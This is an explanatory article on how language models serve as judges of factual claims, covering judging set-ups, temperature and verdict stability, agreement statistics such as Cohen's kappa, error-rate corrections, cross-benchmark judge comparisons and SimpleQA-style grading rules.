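# Language models as judges of factual claims: accuracy, consistency and the capability needed to settle disputes

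## How a language model checks a factual claim

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is and produces an answer by adding one piece after another. People first used these models to write and converse, and soon also began to show them statements, ask whether each was correct, and take the reply as a finding. A model used this way is a judge, and the label it returns, such as "correct" or "incorrect", is its verdict. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

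The practice grew out of the narrower problem of comparing chatbots. By 2023 there were many of them, and developers had no cheap way to compare their answers to open-ended questions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 test conversations, called MT-Bench, and opened a website where visitors voted between two anonymous chatbots. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick the better answer. Its choices matched the human voters' more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

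That figure concerns preference, which is a poor guide to fact. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each with the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a correct solution, it failed in 3 of 20. At least one of the problems was elementary, and GPT-4 could solve it when asked to do so separately, so being able to answer a question did not guarantee being able to mark someone else's answer to it.

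Language models now grade answers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), for instance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers of sixteen other models. Judge models also supply rewards during training, where a mistaken verdict trains the next model to repeat the mistake. They filter machine-written training data and check individual facts in long texts. Some people also want them to settle contested questions. *Judge AI* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a legal judge, and prediction markets, where people bet on events, need someone or something to declare the outcome.

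### Four ways to put the same claim

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being judged, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. For a factual question, x is either a claim or a question with a proposed answer. C is the rest of the prompt: the instruction, any rules for borderline cases, and any evidence the person running the judge chose to include. Changing C can change the verdict on the same claim, even when the facts are the same.

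An invented example is the claim that the Kelmouth Bridge opened in 1931. In this example, the builders planned to open it that year, but a flood damaged the piers and traffic first crossed in 1934. The claim is false, but a hasty reader of old newspapers could easily believe it.

In closed-book judging, C holds only the instruction. The judge has to rely on parametric knowledge, meaning facts that training has left in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. These numbers contain no entry for Kelmouth that anyone could look up. Training adjusts them until the model predicts its training text well, and a fact that recurs in thousands of documents leaves a much stronger trace than one that appears twice. If the training text held five announcements from 1930 and one report of the real opening, the judge may well return "correct". *Judge, Retrieve, or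 Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) names recent events, rare entities and specialised fields as the typical gaps. It adds that the failures are silent, because an unsupported verdict looks the same as a sound one. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) reports a real case in which closed-book judges accepted the answer that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, when the singer was actually Melonie Daniels.

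A judge may also be given the question "When did the Kelmouth Bridge open?" and a reference answer, "1934". Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this set-up as v = LLM(q, r, c), a verdict from a question, a reference and a candidate answer. The judge now only has to compare the candidate with the reference. The year 1931 does not match 1934, so a model that learned nothing about the bridge in training can return "incorrect". The comparison still takes some skill, since "the spring of '34" ought to match. Prompts for this kind of grading try to stop the judge from using its parametric knowledge. The prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for models that search the web, forbids the judge to solve the problem itself, and the one in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes the line "Do not rely on external knowledge." Such instructions do not always work.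 When Lee and colleagues deliberately replaced the reference with a wrong answer, many judges rejected candidates that matched it, apparently because it contradicted what they had learned in training. A judge that does follow the reference will repeat any error in it.

When C contains source documents, the model judges whether they support the claim. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical wording: "Is the sentence supported by the article?" If the document is a set of council minutes from 1930 recording that the bridge is to open the following year, the right verdict is "not supported", because the minutes record only a plan. A careless judge will miss the difference. If the document is a local history that mistakenly gives 1931 as the opening date, the right verdict is "supported", even though the claim is false.

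A judge with its own web search gathers part of C itself. In *SAGE*, by Badshah and colleagues, the model writes a search query, receives up to three short results, condenses them, identifies what is missing and writes a better query. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns a verdict based on everything gathered. For the bridge, the first search might find the 1930 announcements, and a second search about the flood might find the 1934 report.

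Searching the web can greatly improve a model's agreement with human graders. Cohen's κ measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, scored 0.38 without search and 0.70 with it when judging its own answers to questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining several facts. The drawback is that search results change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their 2026 searches after about three months and compared the top three pages for each question. On a scale where 1 means the same pages, the overlap was 0.47 on one question set and 0.40 on another. The error rate among the verdicts they accepted hardly changed, which suggests that the new pages were about as good as the old.

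### From probabilities to a verdict

Gu and colleagues define the judge as a probability function that generates text step by step, although the notation J(x, C) suggests one fixed verdict for each input. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word), and the software picks one.

*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, allows its judge only a single-token verdict, "yes" or "no". Suppose a model judges the Kelmouth claim the same way and gives "yes" (correct) a probability of 0.7 and "no" (incorrect) 0.3. If the software uses sampling, meaning it draws at random in those proportions, ten runs will return "yes" about seven times.

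Temperature is a setting that makes the token probabilities more or less even before the model samples from them. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the software rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the 0.7 probability rises to about 0.84, at T = 2 it falls to about 0.60, and as T approaches 0 the more likely token is chosen every time. Because the Kelmouth claim is false, lowering the temperature from 1 to near 0 makes this judge more consistent but less accurate, taking it from wrong in seven runs out of ten to wrong in all of them.

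Lowering the temperature makes a model judge's verdicts more stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that moving from temperature 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains at temperature 0 because of how providers' servers carry out the arithmetic.

Many judges write out some reasoning before the verdict. The probability of "yes" then depends on the reasoning sampled so far, and two runs that differ in an early sentence can end in opposite verdicts, each with a probability close to 1. When the judge gives its verdict without reasoning first, the probabilities at the verdict position are useful in themselves. Badshah and colleagues computed the entropy of these probabilities, which is zero when one label has all the probability and greatest at an even split.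 They used it to decide when the judge should search and when it should leave the verdict to a person.

Much of the published evidence comes from judges run at a chosen temperature, often zero, but that option is disappearing. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page for a web-programming framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set the temperature, while Google's Gemini silently ignores the setting. Anyone who uses these models as judges has to measure how much the verdicts vary, because no setting will suppress the variation.

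### Scoring one answer, comparing two

So far the judge has looked at one claim at a time. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls this pointwise evaluation and contrasts it with pairwise evaluation, where the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Zheng's team relied mainly on pairwise evaluation. There is a good case for it in matters of taste, since small differences are easier to see side by side than to express as a score.

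Pairwise comparison and scoring measure different things when the claim is factual. A pairwise judge given two false opening dates for the Kelmouth Bridge, 1931 and 1929, may sensibly prefer 1931 because it is closer to the true date, but no one could tell from that preference that both dates are false. Pairwise comparison also introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and it requires more work, since ten answers make 45 pairs. Scores, however, tend to drift when the judge model is replaced.

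Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison can't reliably replace each other. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, yet fail to rank A higher when comparing them directly. It may also rank A above B and B above C, but not A above C. A dispute over whether something happened calls for a pointwise verdict, and most of the relevant evidence here is about pointwise judgments.

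### Right, stable, accepted

A judge that returns "true" for every claim would pass any test of stability, because repeating the run, rewording the instruction or shuffling the evidence never changes its verdict. It is useless, though, because it accepts every false claim. If 90% of the claims in a test are true, its accuracy is still 90%, but its κ is 0.

The example separates validity, the degree to which verdicts are correct, from reliability, the degree to which they stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers often blur the two. Gu and colleagues, for example, define "reliable" evaluation to include consistency, robustness and agreement with human judgment.

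Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make the separation precise with two probabilities. S is the probability that a verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and R is the probability that the verdict changes when an edit changes the correct verdict. The judge that always returns "true" has S = 1 and R = 0. They prove that any combination of the two values is possible, so a high S gives no information about R. They then measured seven real judges on whether scientific claims overstate their evidence, where a single edit might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. With the cut-offs set so that S was at least 0.90, the judges averaged 0.945 on S and 0.319 on R, missing about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict. This shows that the gap exists in working judges, but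 the miss rate should not be read as an error rate for plain facts, because overstatement is subtler than an opening date and requiring such a high S holds R down.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the spread of a judge's repeated scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the correlation between its average scores and the true ordering stayed near 0.88. Averaging five runs hides some of the noise. But *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that agreement with people barely changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0.

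*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), however, argues that logical consistency can serve as a strong proxy for accuracy, and that human graders are too unstable to be a gold standard. Both findings can be true. Among models that people actually build, the more capable ones may well be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency helps to rank them. But it cannot show that any one of them is accurate, because a judge that repeats the same error is also consistent. Inconsistency does prove error, because when a judge returns "true" and "false" for the same claim, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A judge that contradicts itself on 20% of repeated pairs is therefore wrong in at least 10% of its verdicts across all the pairs.

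Accuracy and consistency don't determine whether the parties to a dispute should accept a verdict. Suppose the Kelmouth museum and the local historical society disagree about the bridge, and the museum picks the model, words the question and chooses the documents. The judge returns "1934", which is correct, and would return it every time. The society still has a good reason to object, because it had no say in C and no way to check what the museum left out. Conversely, two people with a small bet may reasonably agree in advance to abide by a judge they know to be wrong one time in twenty, because a better procedure would cost more than the bet is worth.

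## How often the verdicts are right, and how to measure it

To find out how often a judge is right, researchers need claims or answers that people have already labelled correct or incorrect. The judge labels the same set, and the researchers compare its labels with the human ones. Each comparison has four possible outcomes, because the judge and the human each choose one of two labels. Nearly every published accuracy figure combines the counts of these outcomes.

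Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, give all four counts for a judge working on fire-safety law. They collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o also served as the judge, with the official answer as its reference. Two of the researchers then marked GPT-4o's answers by hand. The results, as percentages of the answers they marked, were:

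| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100.0 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and the people return the same label, here 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%. It counts both kinds of error alike, although this judge rejects correct answers far more often than it accepts incorrect ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts, 0.9 / 28.0 = 3.2%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, 10.8 / 72.0 = 15.0%. Chae and colleagues give 10.8% as their false negative rate, but that is a share of all answers, so it understates the 15.0% chance that a correct answer was rejected.

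The judge was strict and tended to reject answers that went into more detail than a short official reply. It rarely accepted answers it should have rejected, but those it did accept included generic ones that left out something essential, such as the ministry responsible.

Cohen's κ corrects raw agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people labelled answers independently, each at their own overall rate. People marked 72.0% of the answers correct and the judge marked 62.1% correct. By chance, both would say "correct" on 0.720 × 0.621 = 44.7% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.280 × 0.379 = 10.6%, so pₑ is 55.3%. Then κ = (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

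The value of κ depends on the share of answers that are truly correct as well as on the judge. The next table varies that share and keeps this judge's two error rates fixed.

| Truly correct | Raw agreement | κ | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 0.82 | 87% |
| 72% | 88% | 0.74 | 72% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.35 | 25% |

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves κ out of its main results because its test sets have lopsided labels by design, and on such sets κ can drop sharply even when raters agree on almost everything. But the low value also reflects a real problem. When 95% of the answers are correct, the judge's mistaken rejections outnumber its justified ones by three to one, because there are so few wrong answers to reject. This matters to anyone whose claim the judge has rejected, and it shows up in the last column but not in raw agreement, which barely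 changes between the rows.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends Youden's J, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. J is 0.82 in every row because it depends only on these two rates. It is therefore better for choosing between judges, while κ is a better guide to how a judge will do on a particular set of claims.

### Correcting a measured rate

People often run a judge to estimate a rate, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. In the fire-safety study the judge's own count, 62.1%, was ten points below the people's. If the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove the difference. Let t be the true share of correct answers, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. The share p that the judge accepts is then

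p = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

and solving for t gives

t = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. For the fire-safety answers, the correction gives (0.621 − 0.032) / 0.818 = 0.72. This result is expected because the error rates come from the same answers.

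The correction is useful for answers that nobody has marked by hand. When the models were given the right legal documents, the fire-safety judge accepted 59.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 18.0% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Applying the same error rates gives corrected figures of about 68% and 18%. The gap between the two models grows from 41 points to 50 because an imperfect judge makes models look more alike than they are.

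The Qwen figure does not change because false acceptances and false rejections happen to cancel at that level. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the crossover point as a / (a + r), where a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate. For this judge it is about 18%. The raw rate is too low above that point and too high below it. Most judges are less strict. With a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%, the crossover is at 75%, and the raw rate is too high for every model below that.

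The judge's error rates are estimated from a limited number of human labels, so the margin of error has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, intervals built around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while intervals built around the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide, however, and averaged 18 to 27 percentage points on human votes between chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. With the fire-safety judge's lower error rates, 200 human labels would estimate the 72% to within about 5 points, however many more answers the judge marked. Without the judge, the same labels would give a margin of about 6 points, so the judge saves little human work.

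A judge that misses most errors is nearly useless for estimating how often errors occur. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught about a fifth of the failures it was meant to find in automated customer transactions. If such a judge reports failures in 10% of conversations and raises no false alarms, the true rate is around 50%. The paper gives this figure as an illustration, not a measurement. If the judge reports no failures, that puts no upper limit on the true rate.

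### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge keeps making its two kinds of error at the same rates. Those rates can easily change. Suppose a second model is exactly as accurate as GPT-4o on the fire-safety questions but writes longer answers, and the judge, which tends to reject answers with extra detail, wrongly rejects 25% of its correct answers instead of 15%. The judge then accepts 54.9% of all its answers. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 63%, nine points below the true 72%. The two models would have seemed only seven points apart without the correction, so correcting makes the false difference larger.

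*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which model judges ranked the less accurate of two models first. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, with Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as judges. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 3 33.0 points behind with Mistral Large as judge and 21.8 with Gemma 4. The 95% intervals excluded zero in both cases, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

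This happened because both judges were much less accurate on Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. J also varied by subject, and Mistral Large's was 0.40 on Gemma 3's mathematics answers. Error rates measured on mathematics would therefore have been badly wrong for biology, even with the same judge and the same model answering.

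Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes the false confidence but may produce a very imprecise estimate. For Mistral Large in biology, the separately corrected estimate was close to zero, with an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler had more success with PPI++, which starts with the share of answers people marked correct in a sample from the same model. It then adjusts that share based on the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on the sample. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies more on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but by about 14 points instead of 5.

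Checking that the error rates look similar is sensible but does not guarantee a good result. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J between them could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 six to nine points behind. When two models are this close, even a slight mismatch in error rates can make one appear better.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the two error rates together, but allow the error rates to vary only within a range that a small human-labelled sample supports. They also prove that if the error rates are instead fixed at slightly wrong values, more data reduces the random variation but not the bias, so the estimate converges on a wrong value. The effect of an error in each assumed rate depends on the share of answers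 that are wrong. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, an error in the assumed false rejection rate shifts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed false acceptance rate.

Shen and colleagues also grouped the cases by how confident the judge was and estimated separate error rates for each group. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% when human labels were scarce. They tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe outputs, so the size of the gain may differ for factual claims. The method should still work there, because a judge is likely to make more mistakes on the claims it is least sure of.

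### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the widest comparison of judges so far. It covers 21 models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments, collected in March and April 2026 with temperature at 0 and built-in reasoning switched off or kept short wherever the provider allowed it. In all three of its benchmarks, the judge compares two answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, including ties. JudgeBench has 350 pairs that test objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. JudgeBench is the closest to factual judging, but it doesn't test whether a judge can tell if a single claim is true.

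Seven of the 21 judges show the range of results. Each cell gives raw agreement, then κ.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 / 0.489 | 0.956 / 0.875 | 0.943 / 0.879 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 | 0.964 / 0.841 | 0.956 / 0.898 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 / 0.430 | 0.868 / 0.715 | 0.920 / 0.834 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 / 0.457 | 0.812 / 0.606 | 0.940 / 0.879 |
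| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 / 0.406 | 0.645 / 0.289 | 0.829 / 0.616 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 | 0.664 / 0.283 | 0.892 / 0.769 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.803 / 0.392 | 0.656 / 0.271 | 0.852 / 0.679 |

JudgeBench separates the judges most clearly, with κ ranging from 0.27 to 0.88. The weakest judges picked the wrong answer about a third of the time, compared with half for random guessing, while Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong less than once in twenty. Newer models generally did better. Among OpenAI's models, κ rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the same three models scored almost identically, at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46, so a developer choosing a judge by that score would have had no reason to prefer the newest one.

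Norman and colleagues emphasize the gap between raw agreement and κ most. The gap averages 38.6 points on MT-Bench (range 33.8 to 41.3), 24.0 on JudgeBench and 10.4 on RewardBench. They conclude that raw agreement greatly exaggerates how well judges discriminate, and they attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement, which is about one third with three balanced labels. The arithmetic does not support that explanation. With chance agreement at one third, raw agreement of 0.85 gives a κ of 0.78, a gap of 7 points. With two balanced labels, the same raw agreement gives a κ of 0.70, a gap of 15 points.

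Ties probably account for most of the rest of the gap. Norman and colleagues exclude ties from raw agreement but do not say whether κ includes them. Their explanation uses three labels, which implies that it does. If so, a judge that picks a winner where people saw a tie would lose κ without losing raw agreement. The JudgeBench results also suggest this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher raw agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 but a κ that is 3.4 points lower. The order could not reverse by that much if both figures came from the same verdicts with two labels, since chance agreement would be nearly equal for two judges this accurate. On RewardBench, by contrast, the usual formula for two balanced labels nearly reproduces the κ values of the stronger judges, so most of the gap there is a real correction for chance. The advice to report κ is still sound, but 38.6 points is not a reliable estimate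 of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

RewardBench also shows how easily a test's design can make κ useless. Its standard software always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is "A" every time. Chance agreement then equals raw agreement, and every judge scores a κ of exactly 0, however accurate it is. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order of the answers to get meaningful scores.

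The judges' rankings changed a lot between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to near the bottom on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from the bottom third to fifth. The largest shift is given as 14 places in the abstract but 15 in the list of tested hypotheses. The κ values support 15, since they put Llama 20th on JudgeBench, not 19th. The paper names both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as top-three judges on all three benchmarks, but the κ values put Claude fourth on RewardBench, which leaves only Gemini.

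Small differences in rank mean little. All 21 judges' κ scores on MT-Bench fall within a 13.5-point range, and JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which gives raw agreement of 85% a margin of error of nearly 4 points. But Llama's fall is far too large to be noise. It suggests that predicting which answer people will like and recognising which one is correct are partly separate skills.

Norman and colleagues also repeated their runs and measured agreement between repeats with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance much as κ does. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the gap between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat agreement on MT-Bench, 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat agreement of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.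 Both judges were repeating a preference for a position, which is why the validation protocol that Norman and colleagues propose measures repeat agreement and position bias together.

Most judges were less consistent on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark, than on MT-Bench. Average agreement between repeated verdicts fell from about 0.94 to 0.91, and the median share of verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places rose from 9% to 17%. For GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 13% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, instead flipped less often there, on about 2% of pairs. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that had worried earlier researchers. The measured preference stayed below 0.011 for every judge, though Norman and colleagues tried only one prompt.

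### Errors in the ground truth

All these figures treat the human labels as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues state this assumption, and their correction recovers the rate that people would have reported, which may not be the true rate.

When false claims are rare, even a few bad labels can distort the results. If 950 of 1,000 claims are true and labellers make random mistakes on 2% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones, they will mark 19 true claims as incorrect and one false claim as correct. A perfect judge would accept those 19 true claims, so it would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 28% (19 of the 68 claims labelled incorrect). Its raw agreement with the labels would be 98% and its κ 0.82. The judge would correctly estimate that 95% of the claims are true, but the correction formula would change this to 93.2%, the share that the labellers marked as correct.

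Random mistakes in the labels lower a good judge's score, while a bad judge can score well by making the same mistakes as the labels. In the invented Kelmouth Bridge case, labellers who relied on the 1930 newspapers would wrongly mark 1931 as the opening date, and a judge trained on the same newspapers would agree with them. Suppose the judge and the labels are each right on 95% of claims. They agree on 90% of claims if their mistakes never coincide and on 100% if their mistakes always coincide. In the second case, the judge scores higher than a perfect judge, which would agree with the labels on only 95% of claims.

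Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers have been too quick to accept language models as judges because their verdicts correlate with human ratings, which may not be valid themselves. They point to vague instructions, missing definitions and uncertainty about what expertise the raters need. Most of their examples concern qualities of writing such as fluency, which leave much more room for interpretation than a fact such as an opening date. But people marking factual answers constantly face the harder decision of whether to count a partly right answer as correct.

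The fire-safety study gives a rough idea of how common label errors might be. Its two human raters had the official answers and the relevant laws in front of them, and their agreement was high, with a κ of 0.88. If each marked about 72% of the answers correct, that κ means they disagreed on roughly 5%. The judge's false acceptances were only 0.9% of all answers, several times fewer than the raters' disagreements. Its false acceptance rate of 3.2% could therefore be mostly label error, or the true rate could be higher because the raters also accepted some of the same wrong answers. The judge's false rejections were 10.8% of all answers, too many to be explained by that much disagreement.

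A quick way to find bad labels is to review the cases where the judge and the labels disagree, since a good judge will be right in some of them. This review misses any mistakes that the judge and the labellers share. To find those, someone has to recheck a sample of the cases where the two agree, using sources the labellers did not use.

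## Grading an answer against a known correct one

A judge's easiest task is comparing an answer with a correct one given in the prompt. Ordinary software does this comparison badly. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact text matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, often because the answer paraphrased the reference or the list of accepted answers was incomplete.

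Many judges of this kind use a prompt from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be easy to grade (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question was supposed to have a single indisputable answer. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so they had to ask "which city" or "which company". A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed.

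The prompt begins with worked examples of three labels, all based on the names of Obama's children. Rules for borderline cases follow, then the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The judge replies with one letter. Applied to the invented Kelmouth Bridge, with "1934" as the reference answer, the labels work like this:

| Label | Condition | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and does not contradict it | "1934"; "1934, I think, but I'd have to check" |
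| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively | "1931"; "Possibly 1931, but please verify" |
| Not attempted | Leaves out some or all of the reference answer without contradicting it | "I don't know"; "Some time in the 1930s" |

The third label, "not attempted", separates models that make mistakes from models that decline to answer. In the original tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and attempted nearly all of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly but left 35.0% unattempted, so it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. If the judge had marked those non-answers as incorrect, the 44.5% would have dropped to 28.9% and GPT-4o would have come out ahead on both measures. The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this problem on its *SimpleQA Verified* results page by telling models to guess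 and reporting only the share of correct answers, so the score doesn't change if the judge confuses incorrect answers with non-answers.

### How well it works

Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the judge on two. In a second check, they had a new person answer 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were correct. More than a quarter of its rejections were therefore wrong, even though it rejected only 1.6% of the correct answers, assuming all its acceptances were right. This can happen when wrong answers are rare.

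The judge in those checks was a ChatGPT model from 2024. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compared two stronger judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both with reasoning switched on. They graded 4,160 responses from 13 models to questions about facts in Wikipedia and agreed on 98.2% of them, disagreeing on about 75. Grading was easy because the 13 models were told to give only a short answer. Agreement also can't reveal errors that both judges make, such as following the same wrong reference answer.

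Calderon and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini label each answer "correct", "incorrect", "partially" (right but more or less specific than the reference) or "other" (a non-answer, or an answer the judge could not assess). Most disagreements arose when Gemini chose "partially" or "other" and GPT-5 chose "correct" or "incorrect". GPT-5 also rejected two answers that Gemini accepted. One gave "approximately 160 million" iPhones when the reference was 159.2 million, and the other credited Heinrich Greinacher with having "discovered" a circuit when the question asked who "developed" it. Gemini was too strict elsewhere, giving "Akshardham" only partial credit when the reference was Swaminarayan Akshardham, a temple complex in Delhi.

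Calderon and colleagues preferred Gemini's label in most of the disagreements, including 11 of the 14 they print. They expected this because they had refined the prompt using Gemini. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, one question asks what the wall around a church in Ollur is called, and the reference answer is "Elephant Wall". Gemini labelled the answer "Perimeter Wall" as "other", and GPT-5 labelled it incorrect. Calderon and colleagues sided with Gemini because the wall is a perimeter wall, but the question asks for the wall's name and "Perimeter Wall" only describes it.

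### Vague answers, extra claims and old references

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that are hard to judge. They had a model grade each response ten times at a high temperature, then read the responses whose labels varied most. The judge was inconsistent on approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, hedged answers, and claims that the information did not exist.

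Whether a numerical answer is graded correct can depend on how much error the rules allow. The original SimpleQA prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. With a reference of 120k, both 115k and 124k are correct because they round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect. Yet one of the prompt's own examples breaks this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres. Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numerical reference. Counts up to 50 usually have to match exactly, most numbers up to 10,000 may be off by about 1%, and larger ones by about 5%. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, a larger difference than the 0.4 points between second and third place in the final ranking.

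A hedged answer can get a different label from each version of the grading prompt. Suppose a model replies that Obama's children are either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia. The SimpleQA prompt lists this answer as incorrect. Haas and colleagues changed the label to "not attempted" because the model never commits to one pair. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rules out "not attempted" for any guess and counts an answer as correct if it "covers" the reference, so a judge could reasonably mark the same reply correct.

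Clearer rules can greatly improve grading without replacing the judge model. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, the judge often labelled irrelevant or garbled answers "not attempted" when it should have labelled them "incorrect". Adding examples of these mistakes to the prompt raised its agreement with human experts on those two labels from 75% to 98%, measured on one model's answers.

Answers that add a false detail are harder to grade. Suppose a candidate gives the right year for the Kelmouth Bridge but names the wrong engineer. Haas and colleagues tell the judge to ignore anything beyond the direct answer, as long as it does not contradict the reference. Under the prompt in *Cortex* (2026), an answer that adds a false claim is incorrect. That standard is sensible if people will rely on the whole answer. But the *Cortex* judge is given only the question, the reference and the candidate,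 and the reference does not mention the engineer, so the judge has to check the name closed-book, from its parametric knowledge.

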